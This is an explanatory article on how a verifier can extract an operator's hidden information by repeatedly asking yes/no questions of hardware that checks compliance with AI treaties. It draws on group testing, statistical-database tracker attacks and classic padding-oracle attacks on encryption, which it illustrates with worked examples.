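# Repeated yes/no questioning of chips that check AI treaty compliance

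## What does a compliance chip answer, and what can the verifier choose?

Researchers in AI governance have proposed that states use secure hardware to check one another's compliance with future AI treaties. The hardware would sit beside the chips that train and run AI models, inspect their computations, and release a single verdict, "pass" or "fail". The inspecting state would learn whether the other side had kept the rules, while the other side's models, data and methods stayed secret. Such hardware is a compliance oracle, a source of yes/no answers about data that no outsider may see. One verdict reveals little, but a state can learn more if it may ask repeatedly and choose each question based on earlier answers. How much more it can learn depends on what the treaty lets it change between questions.

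The treaties considered here would mostly limit or oversee the training of very large models. Such training occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, and lawmakers use the number of arithmetic steps it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP) as a rough measure of a model's power. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act relies on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be enough between a government and companies on its own soil, but hardly between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could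 each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement.

The operator (called the "prover" in the technical literature) runs the chips and has to show that it complies, and the verifier asks for the compliance checks. Neither trusts the other, and both have reason not to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude, under their government's direction, to deceive the verifier. The operator would have to declare its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, and a rival who got hold of these would gain an economic and perhaps a strategic advantage. The verifier may therefore want the operator's secrets as well as the verdict that the treaty entitles it to.

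A trusted go-between could inspect everything and report only the conclusion. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust, and they propose using hardware instead.

### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design encloses each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions passing in or out, and encrypt and sign what leaves. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, including the one that signs claims about compliance. The circuit can also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses. The design would be open source so that every party could inspect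 it for hidden functions.

Each guarantee processor issues signed receipts that record which data its chip processed and how. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches how to use these to add up training compute across a cluster. On starting, each processor creates a fresh identifier and sets its operation count to zero. Whenever its chip sends data to another chip, the processor first sends its entire log of identifiers and operation counts. The receiving processor adds any identifiers missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed. The separate entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second chip that performs 1,000 more, and then gets the result back, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. A log with a million identifiers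 takes up about 30 megabytes.

At the end, the processors reduce the log to a claim. They start with receipts showing that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result. They combine these into a receipt for the sum, then replace it with a statement that the sum is below some limit L. This last step turns a record of every contributing chip into one bit. But Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough memory to hold months of logs, so the verifier could ask about the same period again.

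No state has deployed such a system. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and rated both on-chip metering of operations and flexHEG claims as "requires R&D", the third of four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The mechanisms that treaty verification needs most were the least mature. Ansari reports one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and sufficiently wide deployment four more years. Ansari also reports that international proposals that depend on such hardware are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

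The closest thing to a trial that Baker and colleagues mention is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a feature of existing chips that lets an approved program work on data the parties keep hidden from each other. The parties were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break current versions of the feature. A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026), would place taps on every data line into and out of a data centre. The taps would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the matching data for a compliance check inside a privacy-preserving facility.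 By the paper's estimate, a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

### Why designers want a one-bit answer

The hardware does not limit the output to one bit. Petrie and Aarne also describe exporting results with a signed certificate that contains the detailed log, and Baker and colleagues describe a range of auditor access, from a single yes/no result to unlimited intermediate findings. The case for allowing only a yes/no result starts with the need for secret tests. An operator that sees the verifier's tests beforehand can prepare its models to pass them, so the verifier will want to keep at least some tests secret. The operator then needs assurance that a secret test isn't designed to steal its model.

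Baker and colleagues answer that the operator can confirm that the tests put out only a very small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail, so that "they have little bandwidth to extract information". The operator then doesn't need to understand a test, only to check what it puts out. They offer two further safeguards: the approved program could let a test run the model without reading individual weights, or the verifier could show the operator more of its tests, though this would make cheating easier. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine an extreme version of the same idea, in which government or military data centres are cut off from all networks and release only minimal statements of compliance.

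A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, however clever the test, but the total leak depends on how often the verifier asks. As an invented example, an hourly verdict on each of 1,024 groups of chips would come to 24,576 bits a day, or about three kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the weights of a large model, which run to many gigabytes. But much of what an operator wants to hide is short. A few dozen bits would be enough to reveal whether a project exists, roughly how big it is and which part of the building houses it. Limiting the verifier to yes/no answers therefore protects model weights much better than it protects facts like these.

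### What the verifier can vary

In this example, a cluster has 1,024 pods, which are groups of chips with fast connections to one another. The operator is running an undisclosed training job on 8 of them. The job may be lawful under the treaty, and the operator may be keeping it secret for commercial or military reasons. The verifier knows that the job's total training compute is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, a range that includes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. It does not know the exact figure, the job's dates or which pods are running it. Each pod has its own guarantee processor, which keeps a log.

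Every question to this hardware has the same form. A test program f computes a number from the hidden records of a set of chips S over a time window W, and the verdict is "pass" if f(S, W) is below a threshold T. The verifier can vary f, S, W and T, and the sample claims in the flexHEG overview contain all four.

| What varies | A sample claim in Petrie and colleagues | The secret it bears on in the example |
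|---|---|---|
| Threshold, T | The developer trained this model with less than X operations in total | How large the job is |
| Time window, W | No AI work took place during one particular month | When it ran |
| Set of chips, S | The claim covers this particular set of chips | Which 8 pods it occupies |
| Test program, f | Use of the devices has always complied with ruleset Y | Anything the hardware can read, the weights included |

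Changes to the threshold may need the least approval of the four. Under the update process that Petrie and Aarne describe, a device accepts new rules only if k out of n named parties have signed them, so no single state can impose its own. They suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a parameter within an agreed range could pass with a smaller one. This is sensible because thresholds go out of date. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues also want policymakers to reassess thresholds from time to time. But when a treaty body changes its threshold, even for good reasons, it asks the same chips a new question, and if the old records still exist, that question covers the same past activity. Petrie and Aarne's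 sample code for approving an update checks that enough authorised parties have signed it, but does not count the questions already asked under earlier updates. The operator's protection is therefore mainly political, and depends on whether an update can pass without its own side's signature.

Choosing the time window and the set of chips may not require a vote. In the flexHEG overview, users can have the guarantee processor verify any claims they like, or any that "authorities" ask them to verify, and a claim about certain chips in a certain month only requires adding up the receipts differently. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the auditor decides retroactively which traffic to challenge. Verifiers have good reasons to want this freedom. Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification and focused investigations among the proper responses to an ambiguous finding, and it is hard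 to focus an investigation without narrowing the dates or the machines.

A flexHEG device that its owner has set up purely for verification would almost never force a disclosure, which Petrie and colleagues see as an advantage. Under a treaty, though, the right to refuse may offer little protection. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when an operator refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. An operator with a lawful secret would then have to either answer a question that has little to do with the treaty or look guilty.

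The designs differ most in the test program. Baker and colleagues compare hard-coded tests, whose analysis is fully specified in advance, with human or AI auditors who devise new tests from intermediate findings. Petrie and colleagues favour rules that can change quickly, and suggest that devices might have to install a firmware update every three months or so. An update can replace the question entirely, which gives the verifier much more scope than changing a number in it would. As a defence, the original flexHEG idea, which Petrie and colleagues credit to their co-author David Dalrymple, had the rules restrict future rules, so that no update could require devices to report information back to the authorities. They concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions, because it would take a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" and a bottom layer of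 firmware that nobody could ever change and that would have to be right the first time.

The flexHEG entry in Ansari's taxonomy covers claims about the quantity of compute, the training data, model properties, training techniques and deployment conditions, as well as claims that certain operations did not take place. The entry does not specify who picks the claim or how many times the verifier may ask.

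### Choosing the second question after the first answer

Adaptive questioning means choosing each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Suppose that the verifier in the example may ask two questions about the undisclosed job and may change only the threshold. (The figures that follow are a worked illustration and come from no published design.)

If the verifier must submit both questions in advance, its best choice is to set the thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The two verdicts then place the job in one of three brackets, each spanning a factor of ten.

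If the verifier may wait for the first verdict before choosing its second question, it first asks whether the job used fewer than about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the verdict is "fail", the job is in the upper half of the range, so the verifier next asks whether it used fewer than about 1.8 × 10²⁶. If that verdict is "pass", the job lies between those two figures, which differ by a factor of about 5.6. Had the first verdict been "pass", the verifier would have used about 5.6 × 10²⁴ as its second threshold. Two questions chosen this way sort the job into one of four brackets, compared with three under the fixed plan.

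The gain is modest at two questions. It comes entirely from the order of events, since the hardware does the same thing in both cases, and the verifier gets it from the transcript, the whole sequence of answers. If the agreed limit were 10²⁷, an operator whose chip answered "fail" at 3.2 × 10²⁵ would have broken no rule but would still have revealed the rough size of its project.

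## What can be found by moving the threshold, the time window or the set of chips?

A verifier who keeps asking after the first two questions halves the remaining range on the logarithmic scale with each verdict, and soon knows the undisclosed job's size almost exactly. For the example searches below, suppose that the job has run without a break for the past 240 days at 2 × 10²³ operations a day, for a total of 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations so far. It is the only training on the site, since the other 1,016 pods serve customers, and the test program counts only training operations.

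### Moving the threshold

Suppose the verifier wants to know the job's size to within 1%. The size could be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000, so covering the range in steps of 1% takes 695 intervals. Each verdict can halve the range that remains, so the verifier needs ten verdicts to find the right interval, since nine halvings give only 512 pieces and ten give 1,024. The table shows the search, with all sizes in units of 10²⁵ operations.

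| Question | Threshold | Verdict | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | fail | 3.16 to 100 |
| 2 | 17.8 | pass | 3.16 to 17.8 |
| 3 | 7.50 | pass | 3.16 to 7.50 |
| 4 | 4.87 | pass | 3.16 to 4.87 |
| 5 | 3.92 | fail | 3.92 to 4.87 |
| 6 | 4.37 | fail | 4.37 to 4.87 |
| 7 | 4.61 | fail | 4.61 to 4.87 |
| 8 | 4.74 | fail | 4.74 to 4.87 |
| 9 | 4.804 | pass | 4.74 to 4.804 |
| 10 | 4.772 | fail | 4.772 to 4.804 |

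The last bracket is about 0.7% wide. Ten more questions would shrink it to less than one part in 100,000. Six of the ten verdicts are "fail", so a verifier with a fail budget below six would have to use a slower search.

A verifier who must submit every threshold at the start needs 694 of them, one at each boundary between neighbouring intervals. The verifier needs this many because every threshold at or below the job's size returns "fail" and every threshold above it returns "pass", so t thresholds have only t + 1 possible outcomes. If the verifier instead chooses each threshold after seeing the last verdict, t questions have 2ᵗ possible outcomes.

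The gap between 694 and 10 exists only because the verifier is limited to threshold questions. If the intervals are numbered from 0 to 694 in binary, each number takes ten digits. The verifier could then submit ten questions at once, using each to ask whether a particular digit of the job's interval number is a 1. The ten verdicts together would give the interval's number. Such questions fit the general form of a compliance check, since a test program can compute a digit as easily as it computes a total. But they would look very odd in a treaty. The last digit, for example, shows only whether the job lies in an odd-numbered interval, and an operator who reviewed that test would have good reason to object. Fixing the questions in advance therefore protects the job's size well if the treaty also restricts them to plain thresholds, but it doesn't help the operator if the verifier can write any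 test.

### Moving the time window

Suppose a treaty fixes the threshold by barring any site from performing 10²⁵ or more training operations in any 30 days. A training job that performs 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days complies. But if the verifier can still choose the time window, it can ask about 100 days instead. The same job performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time and fails. This isn't evidence of a breach, because the limit applies to 30 days, but the verifier learns something about how fast the job runs.

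To measure the job's speed, the verifier asks about windows of different lengths that all end today. A longer window contains everything in a shorter one, so the verdict changes from "pass" to "fail" only once as the window grows. The verifier can find that change by halving, as it did with thresholds, which takes nine questions for lengths between 31 days and a year. A 49-day window passes and a 50-day window fails, so the job performs 10²⁵ operations in about 50 days, or 2 × 10²³ a day, with an error of at most 2%. If the threshold is T and the shortest failing window has length w, a steady job runs at a rate of about T/w. Measuring the window in hours instead of days would take four more questions and reduce the error to less than 0.1%.

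The verifier can now date the start of the job. A 50-day window entirely within the job's run fails, but one that begins a day before the job contains only 49 days of work and passes. The verifier searches a year of records for the earliest failing window, again by halving, and after nine more questions finds that this window, and therefore the job, began 240 days ago. Multiplying 240 days by the daily rate gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Without moving the threshold, the verifier has used 18 questions to learn the job's speed, its starting date and its size to within 2 or 3%.

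The calculation assumes a steady rate, but real training runs pause, restart and change size. For an uneven job, the shortest failing window that ends today gives only the average rate over that window. The verifier could then search for the shortest failing window that ends where that one began, and keep working backwards to learn when the job completed each block of 10²⁵ operations. This would still reveal the total to the nearest block, but variation within a block is harder to detect. A job that alternated 25 fast days with 25 slow ones, and performed 10²⁵ operations in each 50-day cycle, would produce the same verdicts as a steady job. Other training on the same chips would also make the verdicts harder to interpret, because each verdict depends on the sum of everything the test counts. An operator could add dummy training for this purpose, but it would have to use chips for it and would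 move closer to the legal limit.

Fixed reporting periods are a stronger defence. If the verifier can ask only about calendar months, every month passes, and it learns only that the job runs at less than about 3.3 × 10²³ operations a day. Allowing even a second period length would reveal more. If the verifier can also apply the same threshold to quarters, every quarter fails, so the rate must be between about 1.1 × 10²³ and 3.3 × 10²³ operations a day.

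This protection weakens the check. An operator could perform 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations in the last 15 days of March and the same number in the first 15 days of April. Both months would pass, although the site performed 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, nearly twice the limit. To catch this, the verifier needs windows that cross the boundary between months. A treaty could grant it a second fixed set of periods that run from mid-month to mid-month. That set would reveal much less than a free choice of dates, but an evader could plan around it too.

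### Moving the set of chips

The verifier may also want to know which pods run the job. We assume for now that the verdict on a set of pods is "fail" if any of them runs the job and "pass" otherwise. Asking about pods one by one takes up to 1,024 questions.

Mathematicians call the search for a method that needs fewer questions "group testing". Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace it to Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 proposed a cheaper way to screen American conscripts for syphilis by mixing blood from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result cleared every man in the pool, and only men in positive pools needed individual tests. In the example, Dorfman's scheme would check about 90 pools of 11 or 12 pods each, then every pod in the pools that failed, using at most about 180 questions in total.

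Halving the set works better. The verifier asks about half of the 1,024 pods. A "fail" means that half contains at least one of the job's pods, and a "pass" means the other half does, since the job must be running on some of them. The verifier continues with those 512 pods, then 256, and after ten verdicts it has found one pod. It removes that pod and starts again. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge, 2013) gives the general guarantee that K⌈log₂ N⌉ tests, with the logarithm rounded up, find K marked items among N. Finding 8 pods among 1,024 therefore takes at most 80 tests.

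Most of the waste in this method comes at the start of each round. With eight of the job's pods spread over the site, a random half has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one of them, so the first verdict is almost certain to be "fail" and the verifier learns almost nothing from it. Hwang's 1972 method starts with groups small enough that both verdicts are about equally likely. In the example, the first group has 64 pods. It has about a 60% chance of passing, which would clear all 64 at once. If it fails, six more halvings find one of the job's pods. According to Baldassini and colleagues, Hwang's method needs at most log₂ C(N, K) + K tests, where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. Here that is at most 72 tests.

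No method can do much better. There are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 pods from 1,024, and each must produce a different transcript for the verifier to be certain of the answer. Since 64 questions have only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible transcripts, the verifier needs at least 65. Baldassini and colleagues proved that the chance of finding all K pods among N with T questions is at most 2ᵀ/C(N, K). With 60 questions, that chance is below 4%.

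A query budget of 60 is below this bound but may still be unsafe, because the bound applies only to finding all eight pods. Simple halving would find six of them within 60 questions. Prior knowledge also lowers the bound. Large training jobs need fast links between their chips, so a verifier could reasonably guess that the eight pods are next to one another. If they are, there are only 1,017 possible positions, and ten verdicts are enough to identify the right one.

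Fixing the questions in advance also hides the job's location less than it hides its size. According to Baldassini and colleagues, adaptive questioning improves group testing only by a constant factor. One fixed plan they cite, which assigns pods to pools at random, would need about 230 questions in the example and would give a wrong answer at most once in 32 attempts. That is roughly three times as many questions as Hwang's method needs, whereas the fixed plan for thresholds needed 69 times as many as the adaptive one. Aldridge and colleagues report that the best newer fixed plans approach the counting floor for very large collections in which marked items are as rare as here, if the questioner accepts a small chance of error. Fixed plans that must never err need many more tests. Random pools work better than fixed thresholds because they partly overlap, so every verdict adds something new,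 while most threshold verdicts follow from one another because thresholds lie in a line.

### Padding a question

So far, one of the job's pods has been enough to make a set fail. A compliance verdict can require more than one, because it compares a total with a limit. Over 240 days, each of the job's pods has performed 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is 10²⁵, so a set containing one such pod passes and a set containing two fails. The verdict therefore shows whether a set contains at least two of the job's pods. Mathematicians call this threshold group testing, and *Generalized Group Testing* (2021) cites a series of designs for it, including early work by Damaschke.

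In this example, the verifier still needs at most 80 questions with the higher bar. It lines up the pods from 1 to 1,024 and uses ten questions to find the shortest run, counting from pod 1, that fails. The last pod in that run must belong to the job, and so must exactly one of the pods before it. The verifier then leaves out the last pod and keeps the rest of the run as padding. The padding contributes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and passes by itself, but it fails when the verifier adds a set containing even one more of the job's pods, so the verifier can again detect a single job pod. It finds the six pods further along the line with ten questions each, then finds the one near the front by using a job pod it has already identified as the padding.

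Padding of this kind defeated an early protection for statistical databases, such as a census office's, which should answer questions about groups of people without revealing anything about one person. The protection was to refuse any query that matched fewer than k records. The system also had to refuse queries that matched more than n − k of its n records, because a questioner could subtract the answer from the total for the whole database to learn about the few records left out. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that a questioner can almost always get round both refusals.

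In one invented example, a college has 12 staff members and a system that refuses queries on fewer than two people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the system will not report the salary total for women who are computer science professors. It will report the total for all women, $90,000, and the total for women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The method builds on earlier work by Schlörer. The questioner must know enough about Dodd to single her out, and must build a new pair of queries for each new target.

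The paper's main contribution was a "general tracker", a single group that works for everyone in the database. Any group with at least 2k and at most n − 2k members will do, so the seven men at this college qualify. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, so the staff total is $194,000. The questioner then asks for the total of the men plus Dodd, which is $119,000, and of the women plus Dodd, which is still $90,000 because she is already among them. These two answers add up to $209,000, which counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so her salary is the extra $15,000. Each of the four queries matches between two and ten people. Once the questioner has the staff total, they need at most four more queries to find any figure that the system refuses to give.

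Raising k gives limited protection against trackers. A general tracker can exist as long as k is no more than a quarter of n, and Denning and colleagues found a version with two overlapping groups that works up to a third. At that point the system refuses about two-thirds of all possible group sizes and has lost much of its use for statistics. Trackers are also easy to find. The paper cites a calculation by Schlörer that, if each category value is equally likely, more than 99% of the possible groups often qualify as trackers, so a questioner could find one by guessing. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), a review of the field, repeats the conclusion that trackers take few resources to build, for any group of records. Software can now search for such attacks automatically. The program in *QueryCheetah* (2024) discovers queries that expose a person's hidden attributes.

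The tracker papers deal with exact totals, but their method needs only a small change to work on compliance verdicts. Suppose the hardware refuses to answer about fewer than 64 pods, and the verifier has already found 64 pods that do no training. If it adds them to any other pod, the hardware accepts the set and the verdict depends only on that pod. Denning and colleagues call filler like this a "mask". If every pod does some training, the verifier can use a busy group instead, as long as it can move the threshold. About ten verdicts measure the group's total closely enough. The verifier then sets the threshold slightly above that total and adds a single pod, and one verdict shows whether that pod is busy. In both cases, the minimum set size only adds a few questions at the start.

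Of the remedies that Denning and colleagues considered, dividing the records into fixed blocks transfers best to a treaty. If every query must cover whole blocks, a questioner can isolate a block but not a person. In the example, a treaty could divide the 1,024 pods into 16 fixed halls of 64 and allow questions only about whole halls. The verifier could then find out which halls contain the job but not which pods. Like fixed reporting periods, fixed blocks prevent a questioner from asking two questions that differ only slightly and subtracting the answers. In another paper, Denning proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the requested records, so that the questioner can't control exactly whom an answer covers. This would suit a treaty less well, because the sample might leave out the pods that break the rules.

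A system could also track earlier questions and refuse any new one that, combined with them, would isolate too few records. According to the 2018 review, remembering and comparing all past queries takes a great deal of computation, and several questioners can evade the limit by pooling their answers. Allied states could do this if they inspect the same chips under separate allowances.

### When the answer is a number

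Systems that answer with numbers leak information much faster than those that answer yes or no, and most of the theory about repeated questioning comes from studying them. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) modelled a database as a string of n hidden bits, one for each person. A questioner names any subset of people and receives the number of 1s in it, with some error added to protect privacy. According to the summary of this result in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018), a simple computer calculation recovers all but a small fraction of the bits if the errors are small compared with √n.

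The calculation searches for a database that agrees with all the answers, within the permitted error. If a candidate database differs from the true one in many places, its count on a random subset will typically differ from the true count by roughly the square root of the number of wrong entries. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, enough random subsets will rule out every candidate that isn't close to the truth. Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the system must either add a substantial amount of noise or answer far fewer queries than it has records.

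The theorem has limits. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the framework does not mean that every database has a unique reconstruction. The theorem is also of little use for finding the 8 hidden pods. It concerns recovering "all but a small fraction" of the 1,024 entries, and guessing that no pod runs the job already gets more than 99% of them right. It would apply to a secret spread across the whole site, such as which pods train models and which serve customers, if the two kinds were about equally common.

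Cohen and Nissim tried the attack on Diffix, a commercial product that placed no limit on the number of queries and protected its answers with random noise. Its maker, Aircloak, invited researchers to break it in a competition in 2017 and 2018. The target was real loan data from a Czech bank. Cohen and Nissim already knew the customers' identification numbers and tried to find out which loans had a particular status. Diffix added more noise to longer queries, so they needed a short way to describe a random-looking subset, and they selected customers by a digit in a power of the identification number. With 3,500 queries for each group, they reconstructed four groups of 73 to 142 loans without a mistake, although the typical error in each answer was about 4. That was more queries than they needed, since about 2,050 gave 99% accuracy in simulations with 100 entries and the same noise.

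*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) simulated how the leak grows with each query when a statistical office checks artificial data against a confidential sample. The simulated sample had 400 records, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. Each query assigned every record a random plus or minus sign and returned the signed average of the labels at full precision. After 40 queries, a standard least-squares calculation recovered 64% of the labels on average, against 50% for guessing. It recovered 84% after 200 queries and every label in every run after 400. A better method, which also used the fact that labels can only be 0 or 1, needed only about 220 to 240 queries.

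Opoku and Banahene found that coarser answers delayed or prevented exact recovery of the labels. Rounding the averages to steps of 0.3/√n, where n is the sample size, postponed full recovery to about 0.7n queries. With steps of 1/√n, or random noise of at least 0.3/√n, the method recovered every label in at most one run in twenty, even after 1.2n queries. A run that recovered 390 of 400 labels would not count as full recovery. They conclude that the protection depends on the precision of the answers multiplied by their number. They recommend capping queries and treating an audit as used up once it has answered about n/2 of them at full precision.

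Neither attack requires choosing questions based on earlier answers. Cohen and Nissim could have written down all their subsets before starting, and Opoku and Banahene generated their signs from a public random seed. When the answers are numerical, agreeing on the number of questions matters more than agreeing on the questions in advance.

Recovering labels from one-bit verdicts takes considerably more questions than recovering them from counts. If each of 400 labels is equally likely to be 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, so no plan can recover all of them with certainty from fewer than 400 verdicts. The attack on AuditLock needed only 240 answers because each one carried a little over five bits on average. A verifier who can move the threshold can work out counts from verdicts, but each count between 0 and 400 takes nine verdicts. Getting 240 counts would therefore take 2,160 verdicts,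 more than five times as many as asking about each label separately. This would make sense only if the hardware did not answer questions about single records.

With a fixed threshold, a verdict often gives the verifier much less than one bit of information. If a treaty sets its limit far above ordinary activity, almost every question returns "pass", and the verifier could have predicted most of those verdicts. It learns a lot only when the total is close enough to the limit that either answer is plausible. The verifier can bring the total for an ordinary workload close to the limit by choosing a longer time window or padding the set with more chips, so a fixed threshold protects the operator only if the treaty also restricts the dates and groups of chips that the verifier may choose.

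## How have yes/no answers been enough to break encryption?

Cryptographers have run searches like these against working systems since 1998. They usually target a server or security device that decrypts messages with a secret key and then checks that the result has the right format. The device never reveals the decrypted text, but it reacts differently when the format is wrong, so an attacker learns the answer to a yes/no question about the text from each reaction. The attacker sends an altered message, watches the reaction, and uses it to choose the next alteration. Several of these attacks worked on products in everyday use, so they are the best practical evidence of how much an attacker can learn from yes/no answers.

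### One byte in about 128 tries

*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes the easiest attack to follow. Many encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed length, here eight bytes, so the sender has to pad any message that ends partway through a block. Under a common rule, a sender who is three bytes short adds three bytes, each with the value 3, and a sender who is one byte short adds a single 1. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding is valid and removes it. If it isn't valid, the receiver usually returns an error.

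The attack also depends on how the method links blocks together. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the receiver runs each encrypted block through a decryption function, which gives an intermediate value that only the holder of the key can compute. The receiver then gets the text by combining this value with the preceding encrypted block using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same string restores the original. Since the encrypted blocks are sent openly, anyone who learns the intermediate value can work out the text.

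An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted block puts a block of their own in front of it and sends the pair. The receiver computes the intermediate value, XORs it with the attacker's block and checks the padding of the result. The attacker can't see that result, but can change its last byte by changing the last byte of their own block. Exactly one of the 256 possible values for that byte turns the last byte of the result into 1, which is valid padding. The attacker tries the values in turn until the receiver accepts, which takes about 128 tries on average. Occasionally the receiver accepts because the result happens to end in a longer padding, such as 2, 2. The attacker can detect this by changing an earlier byte of their block and sending the pair again.

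Suppose the receiver accepts when the attacker's last byte is 201. The XOR of 201 and 1 is 200, so the intermediate value ends in 200. If the original preceding block ended in 173, the XOR of 200 and 173 is 101, the computer code for "e", so the attacker now knows that the last letter of the block is "e".

The attacker can now set the last byte of the result to any value. They set it to 2 and try values for the byte before it until the receiver accepts again, which happens when that byte is also 2. To find the next byte, they set the last two to 3 and repeat the search, continuing this way to the front of the block. At 128 tries per byte, an eight-byte block takes 1,024 questions, and a message of N blocks takes about 1,024N. Guessing a single block would mean choosing among 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities.

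Most of these answers carry very little information. The first question has a 1 in 256 chance of a "yes", so its answer gives less than 0.04 bits on average. Predictable answers, like the verdicts on a very high treaty limit, slow down a questioner who has plenty of tries but don't stop them.

In TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, a padding error ends the session. Vaudenay called a system like this a "bomb oracle" because it either answers "yes" or explodes. An attacker facing one has to guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of getting the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the last two. A compliance chip that stops answering after its first "fail" resembles a bomb oracle. The designers of WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, let sessions continue after most errors, with only an unencrypted warning, because phones of the time had little computing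 power to spare for setting up new sessions. Treaty negotiators might have a similar reason to tolerate a few "fails", since both sides would have to pay for inspections and a restart if a single one shut the system down.

### Narrowing down a number

Four years earlier, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* had described an attack on RSA, which treats a message as one very large number m. Anyone can encrypt m by raising it to a public power e and keeping the remainder after division by a public number n, but only the holder of the private key can reverse this. If an attacker multiplies the encrypted message by sᵉ, the result decrypts to the remainder of m × s after division by n, so the attacker can multiply the hidden number by any s without knowing m.

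The format that Bleichenbacher studied requires the decrypted number to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. These numbers lie in a narrow band, from 2B to just below 3B, where B depends on the length of the key. If a server accepts the altered message, the attacker learns that the remainder of m × s lies in that band.

Here is an example with invented numbers that are far too small for real use. Let n be 1,000,000, let the band run from 20,000 to 29,999, and let the hidden number be 24,680. At the start, the attacker knows only that the hidden number is one of the 10,000 in the band. They try multipliers from 34 upwards, because smaller ones cannot bring any candidate back into the band. The server rejects the first 48 messages and accepts the next, which uses multiplier 82. Multiplying the 10,000 candidates by 82 gives products between about 1.64 and 2.46 million, and only products from 2,020,000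 to 2,029,999 leave a remainder in the band when divided by n. The hidden number must therefore be between 24,635 and 24,756, which leaves 122 candidates. The attacker can now choose multipliers with a good chance of success. Three more questions, with multipliers 203, 204 and 244, reduce the 122 candidates to 41.

Bleichenbacher expected the attack to need about a million (2²⁰) questions for a 1,024-bit key. In his formula, nearly all of these go into finding three early acceptances, which take about 364,000 tries each. The narrowing that follows takes only about 11,000. His tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys needed between 300,000 and 2 million questions. The attacker can then read a message or forge a signature, but does not learn the private key.

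The publishers of the RSA standard responded with a new format, OAEP, meant to defeat this attack. *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (Manger, 2001) showed that a careless implementation of OAEP was much easier to attack than the old format. A receiver using OAEP first checks that the decrypted number is below a fixed bound and then checks the message's integrity. If the attacker can tell which check failed, each question reveals whether a chosen multiple of the hidden number leaves a remainder below the bound. The attacker chooses multipliers so that about half of the remaining candidates fall on each side, which is nearly the same halving search that found the size of the training job. Manger estimated that the attack needed about 1,100 questions for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key, slightly more than one question per bit.

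The standard had warned that the two errors must look the same, but Manger explained why they often would not. A programmer might spell one error message differently or record the true cause in a log, and the two failures might take different amounts of time. The attacker could lengthen the time difference by supplying a larger optional input for the second stage to process. Manger wrote that ten megabytes of this input would make the difference long enough to time with a wristwatch.

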